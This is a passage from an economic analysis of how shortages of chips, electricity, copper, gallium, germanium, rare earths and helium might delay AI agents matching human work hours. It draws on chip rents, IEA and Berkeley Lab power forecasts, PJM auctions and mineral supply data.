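The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is doubling about every nine months (You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*). That is 2.5-fold growth a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. The total stock of AI compute grew about as fast, by 2.6-fold in the latest year.

Capacity for running agents grew much faster. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li also counted memory and the connections between chips, and found that this capacity rose 4.6-fold in the same year. Newer chips account for much of the difference. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI systems, replays real coding sessions on a machine and adds agents until the machine can no longer respond fast enough. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports 57.5 agents per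 chip on a GB300, compared with 1.4 on an H200 from the previous generation. Epoch AI expects growth in agent capacity to slow. Replacing old chips with ones like the GB300 gives a large boost, but owners can make that switch only once.

Suppose A agents are running nonstop and their number grows g-fold each year. The time until they work as many hours as the world's 3.6 billion or so workers is

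$$t = \frac{\ln\left(\dfrac{3.6\ \text{billion}}{4.2\,A}\right)}{\ln g}$$

| Agents at the end of 2027 | Full-time workers matched by hours | Years to match all workers at 4.6-fold growth | Years at 2.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 million | 139 million | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| 100 million | 420 million | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| 171 million | 718 million | 1.1 | 1.8 |

With 100 million agents at the end of 2027, AI would work as many hours as people by the spring of 2029 at the faster rate, or the spring of 2030 at the slower one. AI workers would outnumber human workers nine to one about 1.4 years after that at the faster rate, or 2.4 years at the slower one. In the first section's example, that ratio cut wages by about 60 percent if capital didn't grow.

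The calculation assumes that an hour of an agent's work is worth an hour of a person's in every job, which is far from true today. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees. Agents are also only software, and much of the world's work is physical.

If agents can do a job but do it badly, fast growth soon makes up for it. If an agent needed ten hours to replace one hour of a person's work, the dates in the table would move back by only 1.5 years at the faster growth rate and 2.5 years at the slower one. Using only a fifth of the chips for agents would move them back by 1.1 or 1.8 years. But if AI can't do a job at all, running more agents doesn't help, and the table doesn't show when AI will be able to do it.

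Growth at these rates is also expensive. If a dollar buys 49 percent more chip performance each year, 2.5-fold annual growth in compute requires spending to rise by about 68 percent a year. Investment in AI data centers and their equipment was already 1.4 percent of US GDP in early 2026. If it rose that fast while nominal GDP grew by 5 percent a year, it would exceed 9 percent of GDP by early 2030. Investors would presumably pay for that only if AI was earning enormous revenue by then. If AI's revenue disappoints, the chip shortage could end because companies stop wanting more chips, and people would keep their jobs for a different reason from the one Smith gives.

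### What chip rents reveal about scarcity

Smith's argument requires compute to become more valuable, which should push chip rents up. Rental indexes suggest that rents have fallen, contrary to Patel's remark about rising H100 rents, which would support Smith. SemiAnalysis' index stood at $6.62 an hour in late 2023, and the index that EconoTimes cites was at $2.74 in October 2026.

Chip rents should fall as new chips get better, even if AI is scarce. With performance per dollar rising 49 percent a year, an H100 that rented for $6.62 in late 2023 would have had to rent for about $2.00 three years later to compete with new chips. The actual rent was about 37 percent higher than that, which suggests that chips were somewhat scarcer in late 2026 than in late 2023. However, the two indexes may not be comparable, and H100s were already hard to get in 2023.

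Demand is still strong. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that in late November 2026, H100 rental prices were rising again, while the much newer B200 and B300 rented for $9.52 and $10.85 an hour.

However, human workers compete with AI agents rather than chips, and the cost of running an agent can fall while chip rents rise. The B300, the processor in Nvidia's GB300 systems, rents for $10.85 an hour and runs 57.5 agents, so each agent costs about 19 cents an hour. An H200 runs only 1.4 agents, so even at the H100's rent of $2.74 an hour, each would cost about $1.96 an hour. The B300's rent is about four times the H100's, but its cost per agent is about a tenth of the H200's. These figures are for the model in the benchmark, and a more demanding model would cost more on either chip.

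The market for AI models showed the same pattern in November. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that the average price of a token fell 39 percent in one month while chip rents rose. Customers bought 79 percent more tokens, so their total spending rose 8 percent. Some of them may simply have moved to cheaper models.

Demand could stay ahead of supply for a while. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the number that chips could produce was growing 3.4-fold, and warned that a "compute crunch" was probably near. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or about 700 million each, which suggests how much demand could grow elsewhere. If all software engineers who use AI daily used it as heavily as those at Meta or Apple, they would need 200 million to 4 billion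 output tokens a second. The chips in the earlier table might not be able to produce tokens that fast for long coding tasks.

But by October, Li and Bye were asking whether there would be enough work for all the agents the new hardware could run. The two estimates are compatible, because chips can be scarce this year and plentiful in two years. The tenfold figure also came from a period when many people were trying AI agents for the first time, and Epoch AI calls its demand estimates highly uncertain.

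The shortage therefore looks much more like a delay in supply than lasting scarcity. High prices have led manufacturers to expand packaging nearly fivefold in two years and to build new memory plants. TrendForce expects DRAM sales to grow by 46 percent in 2027, after the 303 percent jump in 2026. Smith's argument would hold in the long run only if there were an input that investment can't increase, and none of the evidence points to one. New factories are expensive, as Rock's law predicts, but so far their output has grown much faster than their cost.

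AGI could make compute far more valuable. If an AI agent could do any job, employers would want many more agents, and compute rents could rise well above today's level until new chip factories met the demand. Workers might do well in those years. But higher rents would also make new factories more profitable, so investors would spend more to end the shortage that was protecting workers.

### If Taiwan stopped supplying chips

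A war, blockade or earthquake could cause a longer shortage than the market would. TSMC makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced logic dies, mostly in Taiwan, and also does the CoWoS packaging. Chips already in data centers would keep running, but the stock of AI compute grows 2.6-fold a year, so at least 60 percent of it is less than a year old.

Suppose all production of AI chips stopped for one year, and 30 percent of the existing stock, the share GATE assumes, wore out or became obsolete. The world would then have 70 percent of its earlier AI compute instead of 260 percent. If growth resumed at 2.5-fold a year, the dates in the catch-up table would come only about 1.4 years later. Rebuilding damaged factories could take much longer than a year, though, and the new factories would need the same highly specialized machines.

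By Smith's argument, this would protect people's jobs from AI for a while. But people's work also depends on chips, which go into cars, medical equipment and factory machines. According to an Epoch AI analysis that Stewart describes, chipmakers end up with $15.20 of every $1,000 China spends on final goods and services, and $5.70 of every $1,000 the United States spends.

These shares are small, but so was energy's share of costs in the earlier examples, and a shortage could still do great damage if firms had no good substitute. A carmaker that can't get a $5 chip may not be able to finish the car. The same shortage that was keeping AI from replacing its workers would then leave them idle.

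## Electricity supply and the forecasts for data centers

More chips add AI workers only if data centers can power them. The memory shortage could ease after 2027, but a shortage of electricity might limit AI for longer. Developers can build a data center in one to two years, while the power plants and lines that serve it usually take much longer. Data centers also share the electricity supply with everyone else, so a shortage that slows AI could raise people's bills too.

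### How much electricity data centers use

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in its April 2026 report *Key Questions on Energy and AI* that the world's data centers used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17 percent more than in 2024. A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) puts the world's total electricity use in 2025 at 28,600 TWh, so data centers accounted for about 1.7 percent. Data centers built mainly for AI used about 150 TWh, but their use grew by 50 percent in a year.

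The IEA puts US data center electricity use at 224 TWh in 2025. The newest estimate from a US government laboratory is 192 TWh for 2024, or 4.7 percent of the country's electricity (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, 2026). It comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab), which has tracked data centers for two decades. The share varies widely by location. In Virginia, data centers already use more than a quarter of the state's electricity, according to EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026). EPRI, a research institute that works with electric utilities, expects that share to reach 41 to 59 percent by 2030.

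News reports often give gigawatts of capacity instead, which makes data centers' electricity use look much higher than it is. S&P Global reports that the US grid supplied data centers with about 64 gigawatts at the end of 2025, but 224 TWh a year averages only 26 gigawatts. S&P Global's figure includes cryptocurrency mining, but most of the gap is probably unused capacity. Operators fill their buildings with servers gradually and keep spare capacity for breakdowns. Berkeley Lab estimates that data centers use only about half of the grid capacity they reserve.

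### Why the forecasts differ

| Forecast of data center electricity use | Latest estimate (TWh) | 2030 (TWh) | 2035 (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, IEA central case | 485 (2025) | 945 | 1,193 |
| World, range of IEA's four cases | | 833–1,008 | 942–1,637 |
| United States, IEA central case | 224 (2025) | 426 | |
| United States, Smith and colleagues | 192 (2024) | 649 (521–843) | |
| United States, EPRI | 177–192 (2024) | 380–790 | |

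The IEA and Berkeley Lab forecast data center electricity use in nearly the same way. Both estimate how many servers manufacturers will ship, how long the servers will last and how much power each will draw, then add cooling and other overhead. But Berkeley Lab's central estimate for the United States in 2030 is about 50 percent higher than the IEA's. One reason is that Berkeley Lab counts every custom AI chip designed by companies such as Google as if it were installed in the United States, because nobody publishes how many go abroad. The IEA also lowers its forecast to allow for shortages of grid power, which Berkeley Lab does not model.

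Small changes in how busy the servers are also matter a great deal. The IEA calculates a server's average power as

$$P = P_{\text{idle}} + u\,(P_{\max} - P_{\text{idle}})$$

where P_idle is its power when it is doing nothing, P_max is its power at full load, and u is how heavily it is used. If idle power is 20 percent of the maximum and utilization is also 20 percent, the server averages 36 percent of its maximum power. If both are 30 percent, it averages 51 percent. When Smith and colleagues make this change for servers that run AI models, their forecast for 2030 rises from 649 to 782 TWh. Reducing chip shipments by 15 percent lowers it to 578 TWh, and assuming that AI chips last four years instead of five lowers it to 590.

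Even the number of chips is hard to forecast. Recent editions of the market data behind the Berkeley Lab report cut the expected number of AI chips shipped in 2030 by as much as half. Expected revenue still rose, because each chip is becoming larger, more powerful and more expensive.

EPRI forecasts electricity use by counting data centers instead of chips. Its low forecast includes most of the data centers under construction and a quarter of those in advanced planning. Its high forecast includes all the data centers in both groups, plus 30 percent of early-stage projects. The range from 380 to 790 TWh therefore comes mostly from different assumptions about how many projects developers will finish.

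Applications for grid connections are a much worse guide, because a developer may apply in several places for a data center it will build only once. In Texas, applications from large users, mostly data centers, rose from 63 gigawatts in December 2024 to over 230 in January 2026. The state's record demand from all users combined is 85 gigawatts. PJM, which runs the grid for 66 million people in an area that includes Virginia, faces the same problem when it forecasts demand. It expects data center demand to grow by as much as 70 gigawatts by 2038, according to Howland (2026), in *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*.

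Extrapolating from Epoch AI's estimates of chip supply gives a much higher forecast than the IEA's. If AI compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and chips do 35 percent more work per unit of energy each year, in line with the past decade, AI data centers would use about 3,300 TWh in 2030, more than a tenth of all the electricity the world uses today. The IEA expects only 465 TWh. With the same efficiency gains, compute could grow only about 1.7-fold a year on that much electricity, so the IEA's forecast implies a sharp slowdown in the growth of AI compute.

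None of the official forecasts describes a world with AGI. In the IEA's separate analysis of how AI might affect the economy, AI raises world GDP in 2035 by at most 3.8 percent. If AI could do every job, demand for electricity would presumably be much higher than any of these forecasts assumes, and supply would matter more than demand.

### How past forecasts turned out

In 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills projected in *Forbes* that computers and the internet would use half of US electricity within a decade. About 25 years later, data centers used less than 5 percent. This figure leaves out home and office computers, but the projection was still far too high. It assumed that power use would grow along with computing, but computers became more efficient.

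Later forecasters instead underestimated data centers' electricity use. Berkeley Lab's 2016 report projected that it would stay flat, according to *LBNL Data Center Energy Reports*, an anonymous wiki page. Use was 60 to 80 TWh around 2017 and had at least doubled by 2023.

Since then, most surprises have been toward higher demand, but the forecast errors that can already be checked are small. In June 2025, S&P Global's analysts forecast that US data centers would need 58 gigawatts by the end of the year, 10 percent less than the centers turned out to use. According to a post on Energy Central, EPRI's 2024 forecasts for 2030 included a "Higher-Growth" scenario of about 403 TWh. Two years later, that figure is near the bottom of EPRI's range, though it is too early to tell whether the 2024 forecast was wrong. Berkeley Lab, by contrast, has lowered its figures for recent years slightly because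 manufacturers shipped fewer chips in 2023 and 2024 than it had thought.

Forecasts for the next year or so therefore seem fairly reliable, and the IEA's projection for 2025 was about right. The track record gives much less reason to trust forecasts for 2030, and very little reason to trust those for 2035.

### What delays new supply

A developer starts by asking the grid operator for a connection. The operator studies whether the existing lines, substations and power plants can serve the new data center safely. If they can't, somebody has to plan the upgrades, get permits, order the equipment and build them. The IEA gives these typical waiting times:

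| What the data center needs | Typical wait |
|---|---|
| The building itself | 1–2 years |
| A grid connection | Up to 5–10 years in many places |
| Transformers, which change the voltage | 2–3 years |
| Gas turbines for a new power plant | About 5 years |
| Small nuclear reactors of a new design | First ones expected around 2030 |

Some of these waits overlap, since a utility can order transformers while it waits for permits. But the slowest step sets the date.

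Gas turbines quickly became a bottleneck. Orders rose by 70 percent in 2025 and reached their highest level in 25 years. The leading manufacturers can make 50 to 60 gigawatts of turbines a year, and US buyers alone ordered about 54. Only around a tenth of these US orders were directly for data centers. Utilities and other companies placed most of the rest, and some ordered early because they were afraid of missing out.

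Turbine manufacturers are expanding cautiously because orders were weak for years. Siemens Energy plans to raise production from 17 gigawatts a year in 2024 to 30 by the end of the decade, without enlarging its factories. GE Vernova is aiming for 24 gigawatts a year by 2028. These plans suggest that the wait for turbines will shorten, but not before the late 2020s.

Local opposition can stop a project even when the equipment is available. In the second quarter of 2025, it blocked or delayed 20 US data center projects worth $98 billion.

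Nuclear power is slower still. Restarting an existing reactor is about the fastest way to add it. Microsoft agreed in 2024 to buy the output of a closed reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner aims to restart in 2027. Technology companies have also announced plans for 45 gigawatts of small reactors, but the IEA expects nuclear plants to supply only about 45 TWh more to data centers in 2030 than they do now.

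### Ways around the queue

Many developers hope to generate their own power from natural gas. A data center in Tennessee ran on more than 400 megawatts of its own gas turbines until a grid connection reduced its need for them. Estimates of how much on-site gas capacity is planned vary widely. The IEA's April report counts over 100 gigawatts worldwide, nearly all in the United States. In her June presentation for the IEA, *Key questions on energy and AI*, Kauf (2026) puts the US total at 47 gigawatts.

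Most of these plants don't exist yet. In February 2026, satellite images of sites totaling 50 gigawatts showed no construction at three quarters of them. The IEA expects on-site gas to cover only 6 to 13 percent of the growth in US data center capacity by 2030.

On-site gas power is expensive because turbines break down and need maintenance. Data center operators want power at least 99.999 percent of the time, but a single turbine is available only 85 to 95 percent of the time. An operator that needs one gigawatt therefore has to install 1.3 to 1.7 gigawatts of capacity. With the less reliable turbines, the power costs about 18 to 22 cents a kilowatt-hour, while large industrial customers in Texas and Louisiana can pay as little as 6 cents.

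AI companies can afford on-site gas power. At 20 cents a kilowatt-hour, electricity for an H100 chip and its share of the data center costs 28 cents an hour, compared with 11 cents at the usual industrial price. The difference would add about 6 percent to the chip's October rent of $2.74 an hour. Such a small increase would barely help workers who compete with AI, and on-site gas makes AI available sooner. But developers who choose gas still have to wait for turbines, and the IEA doubts that this is always faster than waiting for a grid connection.

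Solar power is growing much faster than data centers' demand. IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* forecasts that the world's solar generation will rise by over 600 TWh a year, which is more than all data centers used in 2025. The IEA expects data centers' demand to rise by about 92 TWh a year through 2030. But most of the new solar power is needed for other uses, since total electricity demand is growing by around 1,050 TWh a year and all renewables together are adding about 1,000.

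Batteries can store solar power for use at night. According to the IEA, a mix of solar, wind and batteries can match up to 80 percent of a data center's demand hour by hour at a competitive cost. Covering nearly every hour costs more because it takes much more storage. Data centers had around 5 gigawatts of batteries in 2025, not counting emergency backup, and the IEA expects 20 to 25 gigawatts by 2030. The US grid should have more than 90 gigawatts of large batteries by then. In Texas, batteries are the most common technology among power supply projects waiting to connect to the grid.

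The quickest solution may be for data centers to use less electricity when demand peaks. Utilities build power plants and lines for the few hours a year when demand is highest, so much of the system sits idle the rest of the time. The IEA calculates that existing grids could serve all the data centers it expects through 2035 if those data centers cut their use in 0.1 to 1 percent of hours, or roughly 9 to 88 hours a year. They could switch to batteries, briefly reduce cooling, or move work to another time or place.

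Giving up 88 hours of computing a year, about 1% of the total, is a small sacrifice for connecting to the grid several years earlier. The obstacles are mostly practical. A company that rents out space in its data center often doesn't know which of its customers' work can wait, and its contracts may strictly penalize interruptions. Idle chips are also expensive. Still, the calculation suggests that much of the power shortage is limited to a few peak hours, and that changes to rules and contracts could relieve it before new power plants do.

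### What has happened to electricity bills

PJM's electricity market is the closest current test of whether AI can outbid people for a shared resource. PJM holds auctions in which power plants commit to being available in a future year, and customers pay for this "capacity" through their bills. According to PJM's auction results, the price rose from about $29 per megawatt per day for the year starting in June 2024 to about $270 for the following year. It then hit a regulatory cap in each of the next three auctions. Howland (2026) reported in July, in *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*, that the region also fell further short of its reserve target in the latest auction.

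Every plant in such an auction gets the same price, so a small increase in demand can raise customers' costs a lot. Suppose a region buys 150 gigawatts of capacity at $100 per megawatt per day, which costs $5.5 billion a year. If data centers need another 5 gigawatts and this pushes the price up to $300, the total rises to $17 billion, and most of the increase goes to plants that were already running.

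PJM's independent market monitor estimates that data centers account for nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four capacity auctions (Howland, 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*). That comes to a little under $120 a year for each of PJM's 66 million residents, although businesses pay part of it. For someone who earns $40,000, $120 is about 0.3 percent of their pay. This is a real transfer from ordinary customers, but it is far too small to push a living wage below what people need to live on.

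Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (*Full of Cold Air*, 2026) mainly blame PJM itself for the region's roughly 20 percent higher power bills. They rebuilt PJM's planning model and estimate that errors in the original cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. The two explanations are compatible, because data centers made capacity scarce and the auction's design determined how much customers paid for it. The monitor has also criticized the design, and says that PJM introduced it before testing it fully.

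Customers are also paying for data centers that don't exist yet, because PJM buys capacity at auction to meet forecast demand. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the monitor and state consumer advocates asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it had removed data centers from the forecast. They warned that going ahead could cost customers billions of dollars unnecessarily. If developers cancel some of these projects, customers will have paid higher prices because of AI data centers that were never built.

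Outside PJM, the effect on bills is much harder to find. The IEA compared changes in electricity prices and demand between 2019 and 2024 in US states, the European Union and parts of Asia, and found only a weak relationship. US states where demand grew faster generally didn't have larger price increases. This makes sense where the grid has spare capacity. If fixed costs make up half of a bill and a new data center raises total sales by 20 percent without requiring new plants or lines, everyone's price falls by about 8 percent.

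The comparison is weak evidence about the future, though. State averages can hide higher prices near clusters of data centers, and the data end before PJM's high capacity prices reached customers in June 2025. AI's effect will be even harder to isolate for 2026 because war in the Middle East has made gas more expensive in many places.

Texas has an enormous queue of data centers but, unlike PJM, no capacity auction, and investors there have been adding solar panels, wind turbines and batteries quickly. In March 2026, the prices that traders agreed on for Texas electricity delivered through 2030 were roughly flat. The traders may have expected many data centers to be canceled, but they also seem to have expected supply to keep up with demand from the rest.

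Grid operators in both regions ration new connections mainly by making applicants wait, so AI companies have not simply outbid households for power, even though they could pay far more per kilowatt-hour than most families. Households keep their existing connections, while new data centers join the queue. A shortage of connections therefore works a little like the AI-specific limit in Noah Smith's argument, though new factories and homes may have to wait too. By contrast, everyone on the grid shares the cost of a power plant shortage.

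### A ceiling or a delay

The evidence suggests that electricity shortages will delay data center growth by some years. The IEA's central and highest forecasts of global data center electricity use differ by only 7 percent in 2030, because shortages of equipment and connections limit both. By 2035, they differ by 37 percent, since the IEA expects those shortages to ease. Turbine factories are expanding, solar power is growing quickly, and flexible data centers could use existing capacity. Energy makes up only about a fifth of what companies are expected to invest in data centers through 2030, so they can pay extra to get it sooner.

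PJM is the best evidence that power shortages could last. High prices there have not yet attracted enough new supply, partly because new plants have to wait for grid connections. Julia Hoos of the research firm Aurora Energy told Utility Dive in July that the current system fails to bring in new capacity. A badly run grid could stay short of power for many years, but the shortage would probably push data centers to other regions and wouldn't limit the world's supply of AI for nearly as long.

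Even with the delay, there could be many AI workers. The IEA forecasts that AI data centers will use 465 TWh in 2030. If all of that electricity ran agents, it would power 93 million AI workers at the highest earlier estimate of their energy use, or 1.4 billion at the rate Couch measured for himself. If only a fifth of it did, it would power 19 to 290 million. More efficient chips would raise all of these numbers.

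Until 2028, extra electricity alone would not add many more AI servers. The IEA cites estimates that memory makers can supply enough high-bandwidth memory for at most 25 gigawatts of new AI servers a year through 2027. Data centers add about that much capacity a year in the IEA's central forecast, so chips and power are limiting AI at roughly the same level.

After that, efficiency matters at least as much as new power plants. The table again starts from 100 million agents at the end of 2027, which would work as many hours as 420 million people. It shows how long agents would take to match the hours of all 3.6 billion human workers if electricity were the only limit. The middle column uses the efficiency trend of the past decade, and the last column uses the gain that Ibarra and colleagues reported for Nvidia's newest system, 5.4-fold in two years.

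| Growth in electricity for AI | If work per kWh rises 35% a year | If work per kWh rises 2.3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 years | 2.5 years |
| 25% a year, as the IEA forecasts | 4.1 years | 2.0 years |
| 50% a year, as in 2025 | 3.0 years | 1.7 years |

If AI's electricity supply grew at the IEA's pace and efficiency followed the slower trend, AI would catch up in early 2032, about two years later than if chips were the only limit and allowed 2.5-fold annual growth. Even a permanent freeze on AI's electricity would delay the date only to early 2035, as long as owners kept replacing old chips with more efficient ones. The calculation assumes that AI can do the work and that each task doesn't take more computing over time. If agents took on much longer tasks, they could use up much of the efficiency gains.

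A delay of two to five years would help someone close to retirement or someone who needs time to retrain, but it would do little for a person starting work today. A permanent limit on electricity would protect workers for longer, but only if it applied to AI's use and not to everyone's. If AI companies could buy as much of a fixed supply as they liked, the shortage would instead lower living standards, as Barnett fears.

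## Minerals, water and cooling

Korinek and Suh's fixed factor stands for minerals in general, and Thompson and colleagues named rare earths as a possible limit on growth even with AGI. Other common candidates are copper for power lines and buildings, gallium and germanium for electronics, and helium for chip factories. Both the models and the warnings treat the supply as given, but the available supply of a mineral depends heavily on its price.

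### Reserves and resources

The US Geological Survey's yearly *Mineral Commodity Summaries 2026* (2026) distinguishes reserves from resources. Reserves are the deposits that companies could profitably extract today. Resources also include deposits that might become profitable later, some of which nobody has found yet. Flanagan's *Copper* (2026) gives figures for both and puts the world's copper mine output in 2025 at 23 million tonnes.

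| Copper | Million tonnes | Years of supply at the 2025 rate | Years of supply if mining doubled every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserves | 980 | 43 | 5.4 |
| All resources, found and unfound | 5,000 | 217 | 7.8 |

Copper reserves were about 280 million tonnes in 1970. Mines have since produced more than twice that, yet reserves have more than tripled because companies explored further and learned to work poorer ore. The 43 years therefore don't predict when copper will run out. The last column is more worrying because, at the pace Binder calculates for an automated economy, five times as much copper would last less than two and a half years longer.

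Higher prices increase supply by making poorer deposits worth mining and more scrap worth collecting. Scrap already provides about 30 percent of the US copper supply. Higher prices also lead manufacturers to switch to aluminum, which works well in power cables and much electrical equipment. Mining responds most slowly, since a new copper mine usually takes well over a decade to go from discovery to production. RYT9's *ภาวะตลาดทองแดงนิวยอร์ก*, a Thai market report, describes a recent mining investment, in which BHP and Lundin approved an initial $8.7 billion for a copper project in Argentina in December 2026.

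The IEA expects existing and announced mines to fall about 25 percent short of the copper the world will need in 2035, compared with about 30 percent in its previous outlook. Buyers can't use copper that hasn't been mined, so the price will have to rise to close this gap, until more supply appears or some buyers give up.

### What copper costs a data center

The copper industry often uses a figure of 27 tonnes of copper per megawatt of data center capacity, which comes from a Microsoft data center that opened in Chicago in 2009. At that rate, the roughly 25 gigawatts that data centers add each year would take about 675,000 tonnes, a little over 2 percent of the world's refined copper. The power lines and plants that serve them need additional copper.

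每日经济新闻's *LME伦铜跌幅扩大，现跌3.0%，最新报12050.92美元/吨* (2026), a price report from a Chinese business newspaper, lists copper at about $12,050 a tonne on December 4, so 27 tonnes cost $325,000. Suppose a megawatt of data center costs $10 million for the building and its equipment and another $30 million for the servers, roughly in line with recent projects.

| | Copper per megawatt | Share of original building cost | Share of original cost with servers |
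|---|---|---|---|
| Price in December 2026 | $325,000 | 3% | 0.8% |
| Ten times that price | $3.25 million | 33% | 8% |

A tenfold rise in the price of copper would therefore make the data center about 7 percent more expensive. If the rent on an H100 rose by the same percentage, it would go up by 20 cents an hour, which would hardly help a worker who competes with AI. The amount of copper needed per megawatt is uncertain, and newer designs could need considerably more, but even three times as much copper at the higher price would add only 22 percent to the data center's cost.

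The same price rise would hurt people more. An American house contains roughly 200 kilograms of copper, which costs about $2,400 now and would cost $24,000. The difference is more than half a year's pay for someone who earns $40,000 a year. Builders would avoid much of the increase by using plastic pipes and aluminum wiring, but data centers can use aluminum too.

Copper prices have not risen anywhere near tenfold. London copper reached a record $14,779 a tonne in early September, according to Mining Weekly's *Copper set to test $15 000 as investors await US data* (2026). The New York price then fell 15 percent in November, its largest monthly drop since 2011, as Morningstar's *Comex Copper Ends the Month 15.43% Lower at $5.4620* (2026) reports. MiningMX's *Copper enters bear market as tariff fears and tech slump rattle demand* (2026) attributes the slump partly to doubts about demand from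 AI. Traders have also distorted the market by shipping a lot of copper to US warehouses in case Washington taxes imports, which leaves less for everyone else.

War has also raised the cost of mining. About half of seaborne sulphur passed through the Strait of Hormuz before Iran closed it during its war with the United States and Israel. Some mines use sulphuric acid to dissolve copper out of ore, and the IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that the acid became more expensive. Copper companies had raised their investment by 8 percent in 2025, while investment in critical minerals as a whole fell by 9 percent.

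### The Simon–Ehrlich wager

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the ecologist Paul Ehrlich that metals would not get scarcer. Ehrlich chose $200 worth each of chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. If the metals cost more in 1990 after inflation, Simon would pay him the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich would pay Simon. World population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, but all five metals got cheaper after inflation, and Ehrlich mailed Simon a check for $576.07.

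Simon was right about that decade, but he was also lucky. Economists later ran the same bet for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008 and found that Ehrlich would have won more than 60 percent of the time. That doesn't mean metals kept getting scarcer, since a few large price falls can cancel many small rises. In the 1980s, for example, the price of tin collapsed after a producers' cartel ran out of money.

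Over a longer period, the prices of two metals from the bet have moved in opposite directions. After inflation, copper cost about a third more on December 4, 2026 than in 1980 and tin cost about half as much, so neither has come close to being ten times as expensive.

This is decent evidence that miners and manufacturers can keep up when demand grows by a few percent a year. It is much weaker evidence about an economy that doubles every year or two, because a decade was long enough to open a mine in Simon's time, but most of an industrial explosion would happen within a decade.

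### Gallium and germanium

AI chips are mostly silicon. Gallium goes into power electronics and the lasers that send data through optical fiber, and germanium goes into the fiber itself. Official statistics don't separate AI's share of either, but the total amounts are tiny. In *Gallium*, Schnebele (2026) estimates that the world produced 900 tonnes of newly extracted gallium in 2025. At the average US import price of $580 a kilogram, all of it would cost about $520 million, less than a thousandth of this year's forecast DRAM sales.

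China produced 99 percent of it. China required export licenses for both metals from August 2023 and banned exports to the United States in December 2024. It suspended the ban for a year in November 2025, and Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports an extension to January 27, 2027. The ban on sales to the US military remains, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

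Kumar and Kotasthane (2026), in *Lessons from China's Weaponisation of Critical Minerals*, find that the ban raised prices for high-purity gallium and germanium by more than 200 percent, but that US industrial consumption did not shrink. Schnebele's figures also show steady US gallium consumption, at 18.7 tonnes in 2024 and about 19 in 2025. Imports of gallium metal more than doubled in 2025. Most of the earlier imports had come through Canada, Japan and Germany.

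Germanium was harder to replace. Tolcin (2026), in *Germanium*, estimates that US imports of the metal fell by two thirds in 2025, though larger imports of germanium dioxide, mostly from other countries, made up for part of this. Combined imports of the two fell by about a quarter. The price of the metal in Europe rose from $3,150 to $5,380 a kilogram between January and October.

Both are by-products, and the IEA expects the supply of by-products to respond less to prices. An aluminum company won't mine more bauxite just because gallium has doubled in price. But it can extract gallium from the ore it already processes, which very few aluminum companies do. The world mines over 400 million tonnes of bauxite a year. At an average of 50 parts per million, that ore contains more than 20,000 tonnes of gallium, over twenty times what refiners recover. Companies have announced new gallium projects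 in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan and South Korea.

### Rare earths

The strongest permanent magnets, which let a robot's motors be small and light, contain rare earths such as neodymium and dysprosium. China refines over 90 percent of the world's rare earths. AI software doesn't need these magnets, so a shortage would slow only the production of machines that do physical work.

China introduced export controls on several rare earths in April 2025 and much broader ones in October. It has suspended the October controls until January 10, 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), but it left the April controls in force (The Deep Dive, 2026).

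Countries outside China are opening mines faster than the factories needed to process what they mine. The IEA expects that by 2035, announced projects in these countries will be able to mine nearly 50,000 tonnes a year, refine under 40,000, and turn only about 18,000 into metals, alloys and magnets.

If a humanoid robot needs one kilogram of rare earths, 18,000 tonnes is enough for 18 million robots a year, provided electric cars and wind turbines use none of it. The supply of precision gears currently allows only 500,000 a year. Even at 18 million a year, it would take almost 50 years to build enough robots to match the hours of all 3.6 billion human workers, assuming the robots work around the clock.

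The magnet industry would have to grow a great deal before robots could do most physical work. Robot makers could also use motors without rare earths, but these motors are heavier for the same force. In the meantime, a Chinese ban on magnet exports would delay robots outside China and leave Chinese robot makers with more magnets.

### Helium

Chip factories use helium to carry heat away from silicon wafers. In 2026 helium supply suffered a much larger shock than the supply of any of the metals. *Helium and Rare Gases* (Goodin, 2026) puts 2025 production at 190 million cubic meters, of which the United States supplied 81 million and Qatar 63 million. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz and Iranian strikes then cut off most of Qatar's exports. Russia restricted its exports in April (St. John, 2026, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*), and China followed in July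 (Hsiao, 2026, *China's temporary helium export ban*).

Taiwan looked especially vulnerable because it had bought nearly 88 percent of its imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025 (Hsiao (2026), *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). By July, however, the United States had become the main helium supplier to Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang (2026), *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). By November, a chemist quoted in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) had not heard of any chip plant closing, although at least one American chipmaker's supplier was rationing deliveries.

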